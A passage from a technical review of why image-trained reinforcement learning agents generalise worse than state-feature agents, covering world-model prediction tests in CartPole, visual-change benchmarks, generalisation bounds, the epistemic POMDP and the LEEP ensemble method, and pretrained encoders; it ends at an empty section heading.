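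DreamerV3's LRC fell from 63.8% to 37.9%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe the velocity as having no effect on DreamerV3, and suggest that one reason may be that the velocity reaches the part of the model that corrects its latent state but not the part that predicts it. The velocity error also barely changed, from 9.5% to 8.1%, so the latent state never became much more accurate. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much missing velocity matters to DreamerV3, which produced most of the paired scores in the previous section.

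LRC also has a weakness here because it compares each model's predictions with that model's own encodings, so the target changes from one model to the next. With a single image, LeWM scored 79.4% on LRC even though its latent state contained no usable velocity information. A latent state that leaves out velocity may be easier to predict.

### Scrambling the state without hiding anything

An image also presents positions in an awkward form, since thousands of pixel values change together when the pole moves. To study this difficulty separately, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider went back to CartPole's state features and passed them through a fixed network of up to three layers before giving them to the model. The network was invertible, so its output contained all the information in the original features, including the velocities. They trained a new model for each number of layers.

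LeWM's predictions and scores both got worse as the number of mixing layers increased. It solved the task with the original features and with one mixing layer, but failed with two or three. The mixing network applies a nonlinear function only between layers, so one layer mixes the features linearly, and the failures began as soon as the mixing became nonlinear.

LeWM solved the task when the position error was about 0.5% but failed when it was above 1.5%. It also failed with ordinary images, where the error was slightly above 1%. Lost information can't explain the failures on scrambled features, so learning to unscramble an observation must itself be difficult.

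The experiment shows that a nonlinear observation can cause failure on its own, but it does not measure how much rendering contributes to the gap for real images. Unlike the five scrambled numbers, images have a structure that encoders exploit, because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object.

### Good scores from poor predictions

TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 often scored well despite their poor predictions. Given one image and the true velocity, TD-MPC2 scored 865 on CartPole, close to its 878 from state features, although its LRC after 30 steps was only 5%. LeWM scored poorly even when its short-term predictions were accurate. Supplying the velocity to its three-frame version raised its LRC after 10 steps to 99.6%, but its score rose only from 151 to 178, compared with 757 from state features. Swinging the pole up takes longer than the period over which the predictions were accurate.

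The mismatch arises partly because an agent receives a new observation at every step, so it can correct an error before it builds up. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrated this with a planner that used the exact CartPole simulator instead of a learned model. When they added noise to the encoding of the state, LRC collapsed but the score could stay high. When they added noise to the dynamics, the score fell along with LRC. The policy and value networks may also learn enough about the task to make up for a poor world model.

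In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how much a good score depends on the world model. They froze the world models of five trained agents, trained a new policy entirely inside each one, and tested it in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21. The score fell from −5.5 to −20.9 for DreamerV3 and from 19.7 to −9.6 for DIAMOND, another image-based agent. Each result comes from a single trained agent, but for DreamerV3 the new policies also did worse than the original ones in 23 of 26 Atari games.

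Lu and colleagues suggest that a world model may only need to be accurate near situations that arise under the current policy, because training keeps updating the model with new experience. Their test partly supported this. When they stopped updating the world model but continued to train the policy, DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, but Simulus, another of the five agents, did not.

The frozen models also made visible mistakes. For example, the ball sometimes disappeared in DreamerV3's predictions. The ball covers very few pixels, so a model can reconstruct the image almost perfectly without it. When Lu and colleagues added a penalty for errors in the part of the image containing the ball, policies trained inside the models improved for four of the five agents. DreamerV3's average score rose from −19.2 to −13.4. An agent can therefore lose track of a visible object's position if the training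 objective gives that object too little weight.

### From poor predictions to poor generalisation

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider kept the physics of each task the same in training and testing, so it is an inference that the errors they measured make image-trained agents score worse in unfamiliar contexts.

Image-trained agents coped almost perfectly with unfamiliar gravity in CartPole, which counts against misjudged velocity as a general explanation. The explanation is still plausible in some cases, because a filter that estimates velocity depends on its model of the dynamics, and Komarov and colleagues note that such models can be of limited use unless they are fairly accurate. An agent that learned under one range of gravities might therefore misjudge velocities under another.

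Pole length could still be a special case, because angles are harder to measure on a shorter pole. In the earlier illustration, the shortest pole in Prasanna and colleagues' tests would be 4 pixels long, and a one-pixel error at its tip would give a velocity error of 12.5 radians per second over one step. The longest would be 40 pixels long, and the same one-pixel error would give a velocity error of 1.25 radians per second. If imprecise velocities were the main cause of the CartPole gap, image-trained agents should fail mostly on short poles and do well on long ones.

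## Is the cause hidden state, or images that look unfamiliar?

Images of CartPole show the pole's length, which the state features omit, yet the image-trained agent was the one that failed on unfamiliar lengths. This is probably because a very long or very short pole produces images unlike any from training, while the state features stay mostly within their usual range. Experiments that change only a task's appearance support this explanation, because they show that unfamiliar images alone can make an agent fail. Models that learn from state features make similar errors when those features are unfamiliar.

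### Two explanations for the pole-length result

Prasanna and colleagues describe images as more partially observable than state features. They use this to explain why training across many contexts helped image-trained agents so much, but they do not apply it to the pole-length failure. The argument there would be that an image does not show velocities, and that the agent estimates them badly when the pole moves in an unfamiliar way.

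Several results count against hidden state as the cause. The image-trained agent coped with unfamiliar gravity, even though it had to estimate velocities there too. It still did badly when it was given the exact pole length. It also failed on long poles, where imprecise velocity estimates should do the least harm.

The failure on long poles can be inferred from the study's combined score. The extrapolation tests used five short poles, from 0.1 to 0.3, and five long ones, from 0.8 to 1.0. An agent that scored 1 on every long pole and 0 on every short one would have an interquartile mean of 0.5, far above the 0.169 this agent scored. Prasanna and colleagues also report that giving an agent the true length helped particularly on longer poles, so the agent without it must have been losing points there. Imprecise velocities may still add to the failures on short poles.

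The alternative explanation is an inference that the study did not test. On the scale of the earlier illustration, where the standard pole is 20 pixels long, the training poles measured between 14 and 30 pixels. The test poles measured 4 to 12 pixels or 32 to 40, so the encoder was not trained on any of these lengths. The state features change much less. The angle and cart position have the same limits for every pole, because an episode ends when either goes too far. Angular velocity can leave its usual range on short poles, because one push changes it by about 1.5 radians per second at a length of 0.1, compared with 0.4 at the shortest training length. On long poles a push has less effect than in training, so even the velocities should stay within the training range.

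Ball-in-Cup loosely fits the same pattern. A longer string lets the ball hang lower than it ever did in training, so a feature that records the ball's position would also go outside its training range. The feature-trained agents did badly on that task too, but the pooled scores aren't enough to confirm that this was the reason.

Prasanna and colleagues also asked two of their world models to redraw a pole of unfamiliar length, given an image of it and its true length. For a pole of length 1.0, the model that received the length as part of its observation drew the longest pole from its training range. The model that used the length throughout drew a more realistic pole, with some extra pixels added to the end of the longest one from training. For a pole of length 0.1, the first model drew the shortest pole from its training range, while the second drew a shorter, slightly blurred one. The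 second model, which drew the poles better, also scored higher (0.374 against 0.210).

These are only a few example images. A wrong length alone should not ruin the agent's performance, since the feature-trained agent does well without receiving the length at all. The large drop in performance would have to come from something else the encoder gets wrong when the pole looks unfamiliar, such as its angle. Researchers could check this by using a probe to predict the angle from the latent state and comparing its error on familiar and unfamiliar poles.

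A more direct test would draw every pole at the standard length, in training and in testing, while the simulator still used the true length. The images would contain less information than before, but none would look unfamiliar. The image-trained agent's score should rise towards that of the feature-trained agent if unfamiliar images cause the failure, but should not improve if the cause is lack of information. The reverse test would keep the physics fixed and change only the drawn length, so any resulting failure would be due to appearance alone.

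### When only the appearance changes

The block MDP is a formal model of tasks in which images vary but no part of the state is hidden. Each state can produce many images, but each image comes from only one state, so a decoding function g can recover the state from any image: g(o) = s. A single CartPole image does not meet this condition because the same image can occur at many velocities, though a stack of several images comes closer.

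An agent in a block MDP still has to learn g, and it can learn it only from the training images. It may also rely on features of the observation that correlate with good actions in training but have no effect on the task, which is called observational overfitting. For example, if a game always shows the same tree just before a gap in the ground, a policy that jumps when the tree appears will score well in training but fail when the designer removes the tree.

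*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) measures how much purely visual changes hurt an agent's performance. The task is a simple platform game in which a character runs to the right and jumps. There are 34 pairs of training and test settings, and each pair differs in exactly one visual parameter, with identical physics and rewards. The agent uses PPO with a convolutional network and receives one 128×128-pixel colour image at a time.

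For an agent without memory, a visual change can affect the score only by changing which actions the agent takes in each state. Let ξ be the visual settings, O_ξ(o | s) the probability that state s produces image o, and π(a | o) the agent's policy. The probability of each action in each state is then

π_ξ(a | s) = Σₒ π(a | o) O_ξ(o | s)

Cherepanov and colleagues prove that running the image policy under settings ξ gives the same expected return as running π_ξ with direct access to the state. The drop in score after a visual change therefore equals the difference in expected return between two state-based policies in the same task. An agent that received the state directly would have no drop, because these changes would not affect its input.

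They trained 10 agents for each pair, for 25 million steps each. An episode counts as a success if the character covers at least 490 units, almost the full distance of a perfect run. The table gives average success rates for the six kinds of change.

| What changed | Success, training settings | Success, test settings | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters (such as brightness and hue) | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% |
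| Lighting effects | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% |
| Colour of the level layout | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% |
| Background | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% |
| Distracting objects | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% |
| Appearance of the character | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% |

A policy that ignores the image and holds down "right" and "jump" for the whole episode succeeds 59% of the time, although the penalty for jumping gives it a very poor total reward. Agents facing an unfamiliar filter succeeded only 11% of the time. They still covered most of the distance, with an average loss in distance of just 11.7%, but usually failed to finish.

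Some of the most damaging changes to the images hide nothing from the agent. Shifting every hue by 180 degrees cut the success rate by 98.8%, although every object kept its position and outline. Changing a plain black background to plain purple cut it by 92.2%. Hidden state can't explain these failures, because although one image doesn't show whether the character is rising or falling, that was equally true in training.

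Other changes may also hide state. Adding seven shapes identical to the character cut success by 92.0%, perhaps because a single image no longer shows which shape the agent controls. Adding characters with 27 different designs had no effect on an agent whose own character was a skeleton. Heavy random noise, which could both look unfamiliar and obscure the level, cut success by 85.6%.

The variety of the training images made a large difference to generalisation. Agents trained on a black background lost 93.3% of their success when tested on 128 different background pictures. Agents trained on one picture and tested on another lost 9.6%, and those trained on three pictures lost nothing. When tested on three new background colours, agents trained on red, green and blue lost 18.8%, compared with 98.9% for agents trained on black alone. Training on many pole lengths similarly helped the image-trained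 CartPole agent, but mostly on lengths within the training range.

The averages in the table do not estimate how much a typical visual change would hurt, because Cherepanov and colleagues chose the 34 pairs to include both mild and severe failures. They based that choice on a pilot study with the same kind of agent, and a different agent might produce a different ranking. They also recorded each agent's best result at any point in training, separately for the training and test settings. This makes the collapses more striking, because even the best success rate in the test settings was often close to zero.

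### A limit on the damage from a visual change

Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, derive an upper limit on how much an agent's return can change between training and testing. In their model, an encoder ϕ turns an image s into a representation ϕ(s), and the policy chooses an action from that representation. At test time, a function f changes the image, for example by replacing the background. As in a block MDP, the image contains the full state. The proof needs these assumptions:

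- A small change in the state or action causes at most a proportionally small change in the next state and in the reward. The same holds for the encoder's response to an image and the policy's response to a representation. Each of these relationships has a Lipschitz constant L, which is the largest possible ratio between the change in the output and the change in the input.
- Changing the image moves its representation by at most ϱ, so ‖ϕ(f(s)) − ϕ(s)‖ ≤ ϱ for every s.
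- The test environment's next states differ from those in training by at most ζ, and its starting states by at most ε.

For a fixed policy, a discount factor γ and steps t from 0 to T, the difference in expected return is then at most

λζ Σₜ γᵗ(νᵗ − 1)/(ν − 1) + λε Σₜ γᵗνᵗ + L_r L_π ϱ Σₜ γᵗ

Here L_π measures how strongly the action responds to the representation, and L_r measures how strongly the reward responds to the action. The constant ν limits how fast two nearby runs can move apart at each step, and λ limits how much a difference in state can change the reward. The full bound adds two terms that account for the limited number of training episodes and shrink as that number grows.

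The last of the three terms accounts for the visual change. If the representation moves by at most ϱ, the action changes by at most L_π ϱ, and the reward at that step changes by at most L_r L_π ϱ. Summing the discounted reward bounds over all steps gives the term.

Lyu and colleagues call the representation distance ϱ the most critical factor because it is the only one a designer can control. The physical system determines ζ and ε. Even so, a small change in the dynamics could dominate the bound over a long episode. With γ = 0.99, ν = 1.05 and T = 100, the sum that multiplies ζ is over 23,000, while the sum that multiplies ϱ is about 64.

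The proof also leaves out part of the damage from a visual change. It compares the two sets of actions along the same sequence of states, but in practice a wrong action leads to a different next state. In CartPole, for example, the agent earns one point per step whichever way it pushes, so L_r is zero and the visual term disappears, even if the agent misreads every image and drops the pole. Allowing the states to drift apart adds another term. It has the same form as the dynamics term, but ζ is replaced by the product of ϱ, L_π and the constant for how strongly the next state responds to the action. The representation distance then matters even more than in the published bound.

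Lyu and colleagues trained six existing algorithms on plain scenes, including a walking robot and a task in which a finger spins an object. They then changed the colours or put videos in the background, and measured how far each agent's representations and actions shifted. The shifts were generally smallest for the algorithms with a reputation for coping well with visual changes. This agrees with the theory, but six algorithms can show only a rough association. The shifts in actions are better evidence than the shifts in representations, which are hard to compare across encoders because one encoder may simply produce larger numbers.

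The model excludes changes to the physical structure of the agent's body, and a longer pole seems to be such a change. An ideal encoder should ignore a new background, but a longer pole moves differently. Still, the feature-trained agent's results show that ignoring the length would have worked very well in CartPole.

### State features can look unfamiliar too

A short vector of numbers, like an image, can fall outside the range seen in training. Mesbah and Wu (2026) tested this in *Before We Adapt* using FourRooms, a grid of four rooms in which the agent can turn left, turn right or move forward one square. They trained models in one room and measured how well the models predicted the result of a single action in the others, where the same rules of movement applied. They used two agents that learn a model of their environment, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC (the predecessor of TD-MPC2), and trained six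 copies of each for every kind of input.

All the inputs included the direction the agent faced. One version added the agent's global coordinates. Another added the distances to the nearest obstacle or wall in front, behind, to the left and to the right. A third added both.

Both agents' predictions got worse in new rooms when the input was global coordinates, especially in rooms further outside the coordinate range used in training. The predictions stayed much more accurate with local distances, and the combined input gave results in between. Adding coordinates to the distances therefore gave the models more information but made them generalise less well. The visible pole length may have had the same effect in CartPole.

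The rooms also had different layouts, so Mesbah and Wu ran further tests that separated the two changes. In one, they kept the layout and moved the whole room by 26 or 39 squares, two or three times its width. Moving forward still had the same effect, but the coordinates were new, and models that used coordinates made larger errors. The local distances do not change when a room moves, so good results with them follow almost directly from the design. Mesbah and Wu call the local distances an optimistic reference point.

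In another test they left the room where it was and moved the obstacles. Models with only coordinates then made errors around them because their input doesn't include obstacle positions. These errors come from hidden state, whereas those in the moved room come from unfamiliar coordinates, so the same kind of input can suffer from both problems.

TD-MPC's learned encoder could in principle have discarded the irrelevant part of the coordinates, but it did not do so reliably. Mesbah and Wu trained simple probes to predict the agent's direction and its position within the room from the latent state. Probes that worked in the training room did not always work in the others, and the largest failures occurred when the room was moved and the inputs were coordinates. These experiments measured errors in one-step predictions, so they do not show how much reward an agent would lose.

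Symbols raise a related difficulty, because their numbers are only labels. A new pole length is at least close to a familiar one, but symbol 7 may have nothing in common with symbol 6. In *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023), the observation is a small grid with two ID numbers for each square, one for the tile's type and one for its colour. Nikulin and colleagues warn against treating these grids as images and recommend an embedding, a table that gives each number its own learned vector. Training adjusts a vector only when its number appears, so an object type or colour that first appears at test time still has the arbitrary vector it started with. New combinations of a known type and a known colour should cause less trouble, since both vectors have been trained.

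### Why compact descriptions transfer

Local distances work well in FourRooms because many places share the same description. An agent standing one square from a wall can use what it learned at any other wall. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give a theory of this advantage. Their agent sorts everything it has observed and done into a limited number of abstract states, and chooses its actions using only the abstract state. It trains from one set of starting positions and is tested from another, which may share no positions with the first.

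The loss in return at test time has a proven upper limit with two parts: the error from treating different situations as the same, and the error from applying a model of the training task to the test task. Describing situations in more detail reduces the first error but can increase the second, because the agent is more likely to meet a description it never saw in training.

With further assumptions, they relate both errors to the number of abstract states, N. If A is the number of actions and M the number of training steps, the loss is at most of the order of

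1/Nᴬ + (1 − u)ε + u + B, where u = (N − 1)/(M + N − 1)

The first term is the loss from merging situations, and it shrinks as N grows. ε is the remaining error on abstract states the agent visited in training, and B covers real differences between the two tasks. The term u is roughly the share of test time the agent spends in abstract states it never visited in training. After 10,000 training steps, u is about 1% with 100 abstract states and 50% with 10,000. The total loss is therefore high when there are very few abstract states, falls as their number grows, and then rises again.

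Mustakim and Lehnert demonstrate the trade-off with a version of the children's game "hot and cold". The agent moves around an endless grid and learns only whether its last step took it closer to the goal or further away. They built a table of the best actions for every recent history that could arise when starting within three steps of the goal, then tested it from 50 steps away. A memory of one or two steps led to many mistakes, because it often left the direction of the goal unclear. A memory of four steps worked much better. Longer memories did worse, because the test produced histories missing from the table, and the agent moved at random when it met one.

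A second example has no such trade-off. The agent starts on a line and sees a sign that points left or right towards the goal. After that it sees nothing useful. An agent that remembers only the sign needs three abstract states (left, right and finished), and it still acts perfectly when the goal is much further away than in training. An agent that uses its entire history soon does no better than random, because the longer journey produces histories it has never seen.

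In these terms, CartPole's state features merge poles of different lengths. A pole that leans two degrees and falls at a given speed has the same description whether it is long or short. Merging them does little harm here, though it would do more in a task where the best action depended strongly on length. Images keep the lengths apart, so each new length produces new descriptions. This is only an analogy, because the theory covers new starting positions rather than new appearances, and it treats every abstract state as separate. A neural network can sometimes carry over what it learned from one image to a similar one, which is why image-trained agents coped with new lengths that fell between the training lengths.

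## Why can limited training make a visible task partly hidden?

An agent can see the full state of a new situation and still not know how to act, because its training is consistent with several accounts of how the environment works. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) showed in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this uncertainty turns a fully observed task into a partially observed one at test time. The best policy may then need memory or randomness, even if neither helps in training.

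In one example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. A hand-drawn map shows exactly which enclosure they live in, so nothing is hidden. The robot can follow the map, or it can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. After practising in a few zoos, it can read every training map perfectly, so following the map works better in training. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better in new zoos by looking through the windows.

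### The epistemic POMDP

Let D be everything the agent experienced in training. Many MDPs fit D equally well but differ in situations the agent has not met. A prior distribution over possible MDPs, combined with D, gives a posterior distribution P(M | D), which is the probability of each MDP M given the training data. Ghosh and colleagues use it to define what they call the epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"). Each episode goes as follows:

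1. Draw an MDP M from P(M | D), without telling the agent which one it is.
2. Let the agent act in M until the episode ends, observing the full state s at every step.

The state of this POMDP is the pair (M, s), and the agent observes only s. A hidden context such as gravity has the same form, but M is a complete set of rules covering every context rather than a single context. The robot in the zoo can see its context, which is the map, but lacks the correct rule for reading maps.

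If J_M(π) is the expected return of policy π in M, the expected return in the epistemic POMDP is

J(π) = E[J_M(π)], with M drawn from P(M | D)

Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return at test time. Given the training data, the true environment is a draw from the posterior, so the expected test return is the average of J_M(π) over the posterior. The expected return in the POMDP is the same average, because each episode draws a new M from the posterior. The best policy for the POMDP therefore has the highest expected test return.

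The result holds only if the prior is correct, and nobody has a correct prior over all the ways an image might relate to the right action. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* that the agent always acts in an ordinary MDP, and the POMDP describes its uncertainty about which one.

### A guessing game

Suppose an agent has to name the object in a picture and can keep guessing until it is right, losing one point for each wrong guess. The picture determines the label, so the task is fully observed. Suppose also that, for a new picture, the training data leave three possible labels, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

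The best strategy is to try the labels in order from most to least likely. It makes no wrong guesses with probability 0.6, one with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.1, for an average of 0.5. The agent must remember its earlier guesses, because the picture stays the same and doesn't show which labels are left. After a wrong first guess, the probabilities of the other two labels rise to 0.75 and 0.25.

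An agent without memory has to use the same probabilities for every guess. If it picks label y with probability π(y), and y is correct, it makes 1/π(y) − 1 wrong guesses on average. Averaging over the three labels gives

expected wrong guesses = Σ p(y)/π(y) − 1

The average number of wrong guesses is smallest when π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y). Here that means choosing the three labels with probabilities of about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, which gives an average of 1.7.

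Standard reinforcement learning finds neither strategy. Every MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless. In this game, an agent following that policy always guesses the label it has learned for the picture, so if the label is wrong, it repeats the same wrong guess for ever. The table compares five strategies, the last of which is limited to 20 guesses.

| Strategy | Average wrong guesses |
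|---|---|
| Process of elimination | 0.5 |
| Most likely label first, then uniformly at random | 1.2 |
| At random, in proportion to the square roots | 1.7 |
| Uniformly at random | 2.0 |
| Most likely label every time | 8.0 |

Ghosh and colleagues ran this game with FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes in ten categories. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action and picks the highest, on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. An episode ended after 20 guesses. They gave the agent a record of every possible guess for every training picture to rule out poor exploration as a cause of failure.

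One experiment compared a DQN agent with a version that guessed at random after a first mistake, and with a classifier that worked by elimination. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the DQN agent did worst on new ones. Once an agent can label every training picture, it never needs a second guess, so training doesn't teach it what to do after a mistake.

Repeating mistakes greatly increases an agent's errors, even when its first guess is usually right. For example, an agent that labels 90% of new pictures correctly on its first guess would average two wrong guesses per picture if it always repeated that guess, but only about 0.9 if it guessed randomly after the first mistake.

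### When memory or randomness helps

Uncertainty about the environment does not always matter. Ghosh (2021) explains in *Why generalization in RL is difficult* that if every labelling rule that fits the training data gives a picture the same label, the agent can use that label. Similarly, if one policy is optimal in every MDP that remains possible, the agent loses nothing by following it.

A policy can be optimal in most of the possible environments and still do badly on average. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step in 99% of them and loses 200 in the rest. Taking it every time is optimal with probability 0.99 but loses about 1 point per step on average. Choosing at random between that action and doing nothing loses half as much.

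The best policy can even avoid every action that is optimal in some possible environment. In another of the proofs, two environments are equally likely. One action earns 1 point in the first and loses 2 in the second, and another action does the reverse. Each action loses half a point on average, so an agent without memory should do nothing, which earns zero. An agent with memory could do much better over a long episode, as in Biedenkapp's example with two contexts and two actions.

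Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere is not a reliable substitute for memory, because the agent should act randomly only where it is uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues show this with a branching path whose goal is at either the far left or the far right. The best memoryless policy picks a side at random at the first fork and then keeps to it, so it reaches the goal half the time. If the path has 20 forks and the agent also takes a wrong turn one time in ten at each later fork, its success rate falls to about 7%.

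### LEEP

With image observations, computing the posterior over environments is impractical. Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP (LEEP), approximates it by training several policies on different samples of the training data. They tested it on Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically, using 200 training levels per game and 64×64-pixel colour images. LEEP works as follows:

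1. It draws four samples of the training levels with replacement, so the samples overlap. Each one stands for a possible environment.
2. It trains one policy on each sample with PPO.
3. It combines them into a single policy by taking the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one.
4. During training, it penalises each policy πᵢ for differing from the combined policy π. The loss is L_PPO(πᵢ) + α E[KL(πᵢ ‖ π)], with α = 1.

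The combined policy acts more randomly where its members disagree. For example, if one policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the combined probabilities are about 0.53 and 0.47. If both policies give 0.9 and 0.1, so does the combination. This randomness can stop an agent from repeating a mistake for ever, but LEEP has no memory, so it cannot rule out actions that have already failed.

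Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four games in which earlier studies had found large generalisation gaps. Across five seeds, LEEP clearly beat PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish it matched PPO, though its results varied less between seeds. LEEP's four policies together used no more game experience than the single PPO agent. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of an untrained policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

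Removing or replacing parts of LEEP made it perform worse. In Maze, four policies trained without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP. Averaging the policies instead of taking the highest probability also gave worse results. Distral, an earlier method with a similar structure, learned the training levels faster than LEEP but did not generalise as well.

The benefit of an ensemble does not prove that the epistemic POMDP is the right explanation. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports experiments in which larger ensembles of policies trained to copy an existing agent also generalised better, but its theory relies on symmetries in the task.

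### Later tests

In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) tested LEEP on all 16 Procgen games, using the original code and settings, and compared it with PPO and their own method, ExpGen. The table gives average scores for six games after 25 million steps of training on 200 levels.

| Game | PPO, training levels | LEEP, training levels | PPO, new levels | LEEP, new levels | ExpGen, new levels |
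|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9.1 | 9.4 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 6.1 | 7.1 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| BigFish | 8.9 | 8.9 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Dodgeball | 6.4 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Miner | 11.3 | 1.9 | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 5.3 | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 |

LEEP beat PPO on new levels in only three of the 16 games: Maze, Heist and BigFish. In Miner and StarPilot it scored badly even on the training levels, so its main problem there was learning the game at all. After longer training (50 million steps), LEEP outscored PPO in all four games from the original study, including Dodgeball, but in Miner it still scored only 0.8 against PPO's 8.8.

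ExpGen replaces LEEP's random actions with deliberate exploration. It trains ten policies to earn reward and another policy with memory to visit as many different states as possible. If enough of the ten select the same action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent follows the exploration policy for a few steps. When Zisselman and colleagues used random actions instead of the exploration policy, the score in Maze fell from 8.2 to 6.2.

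Exploration works well here because it carries over to new levels much better than reward-seeking does. In Maze, the exploration policy's own score was only 1.7% lower on new levels than on training levels, while the score of a policy trained on the game's reward was 38.8% lower. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that a route to one particular goal is easier to memorise than a way of searching a maze.

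Memory did not help an agent that trained only for reward. Adding a recurrent network to PPO changed its score on new mazes from 5.6 to 5.4. In another test, a recurrent agent could see its own position but not the walls or the goal. It succeeded in 85% of its 128 training mazes but did no better than a random policy in new ones. It had learned to identify which training maze it was in. An agent may therefore need both memory and training that rewards it for adapting to unfamiliar situations.

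Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, taught such behaviour by example. Human operators guided a robot arm to push a peg into a hole, and the robot's recurrent network learned to copy them from camera images. For some demonstrations, software hid the shape of the hole from the operator, who had to feel for the right position. The robot saw the full images in both cases. After training on square and star-shaped pegs, robots that copied the fully informed operators inserted two new shapes on 20% and 17% of attempts, compared with 100% and 96% for those that copied the "blindfolded" operators. This is imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but it supports the idea that searching generalises better than going straight to a known answer.

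Agents that receive state features can face the same problem. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings, which leaves them uncertain about actions that rarely appear in the data. They trained 100 world models on the same recordings, then trained a recurrent agent in imagined episodes, each generated by one of those models. This follows the construction of the epistemic POMDP quite closely. They also trained a version of the agent that received only the current state.

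| Tasks | With history | Current state only |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, D4RL recordings | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| Locomotion, NeoRL recordings | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| Handling objects | 42.2 | 36.4 |
| Guiding a four-legged robot through a maze | 43.2 | 1.3 |

History made a very large difference in the maze tasks and modest differences in two other groups, but it slightly reduced the score in the fourth. The position paper *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents trained this way should learn to explore and correct themselves at test time, even when they can observe the full state.

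### Do images leave more uncertainty than state features?

Limited training plausibly leaves an agent more uncertain when it sees images than when it sees state features. A 64×64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, and many rules for reading such images can give the same answers on every training image but different answers on a new one. In the guessing game, replacing each picture with its correct label would remove the uncertainty completely. State features don't always give the answer, though. An agent with a list of wall positions would not need to find the walls in a picture, but it would still have to plan a route through an unfamiliar maze.

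None of these studies measures how much this contributes to the generalisation gap between images and state features. The FashionMNIST and Procgen experiments used only images, and Ni, Derman and colleagues used only state features. A direct test would be to train several agents on each kind of input in the same contexts, then compare how often agents with the same input disagree in new contexts. More disagreement among the image-trained agents would suggest that training on images had left more uncertainty.

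This explanation is compatible with the idea that image-trained CartPole agents fail because the pole looks unfamiliar, since rules that fit the training data are likely to lead to different actions on unfamiliar images. Training on 100 pole lengths was enough for a perfect score within the training range, so any remaining uncertainty did little harm there. Outside that range, exploring would probably help less than in a maze, because an agent can go back after a wrong turn in a maze, but a short run of wrong pushes in CartPole ends the episode.

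## Can a visual encoder learn features that transfer as well as the true state?

Better encoders and training methods can make image-trained agents far more robust to changes in appearance. Whether their features transfer as well as the true state is still unknown, because the main studies of these methods did not test a state-trained agent under the same changes. None of them varied the physics in a controlled way either. The methods fall into three groups: pretraining the encoder, altering the training images, and using the true state only during training.

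### Pretrained encoders

An encoder that trains alongside the policy learns only from images of its own task. If the table in those images never changes, the encoder can come to depend on the table's colour without hurting training performance. Pretraining first exposes the encoder to a wider set of images. The designer can then freeze the encoder, so that reinforcement learning can't change it, or tune some or all of its layers on the new task.

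Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) ran the largest study of frozen encoders, *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*. In their tasks, a robot finger with three joints had to reach for a cube or push it to a target. They trained 240 variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers (here ten) and learn by reconstructing the image from them. The training images showed cubes in eight colours. They then froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies on only four of the colours, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a common model-free algorithm.

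This set-up separates colours that are new only to the policy from colours that are also new to the encoder. In the reaching task, the researchers also replaced the cube with a sphere, a shape that neither the encoder nor the policies had been trained on. When the sphere had a colour from the policy's training, every policy brought the finger within 5 cm of it on average. When only the encoder had been trained on the colour, more than 98.5% of policies did so. When neither had, the figure fell to almost 70%.

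Träuble and colleagues then ran 50 of the policies on a real robot without further training. About 80% of these placed the finger within 5 cm of a green or blue cube, but a typical policy might do worse, because they had picked policies whose encoders did well in a separate test on real images.

The separate test measured how accurately a probe could predict quantities such as the cube's position from the encoder's output on images outside the training range. Low probe error correlated with good generalisation by the agents that used the encoder. The agents' training scores did not predict how well they generalised to images that were unfamiliar to the encoder.

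State features give each physical quantity its own number. Some encoders come close to this, a property called disentanglement. Among encoders that were equally accurate on familiar images, the more disentangled ones did not lead to better generalisation. Adding noise to the images during pretraining improved generalisation to colours that were new to the encoder and to the real robot.

These agents had an easier task than an agent that learns from images alone, because they received the finger's joint angles and velocities directly and needed the images for little more than the object's position. The simulated tests changed only appearance and shape. The real robot's physics also differs from the simulator's, but Träuble and colleagues did not measure that effect separately. They also did not run an agent with the cube's true position for comparison.

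### How much tuning to allow

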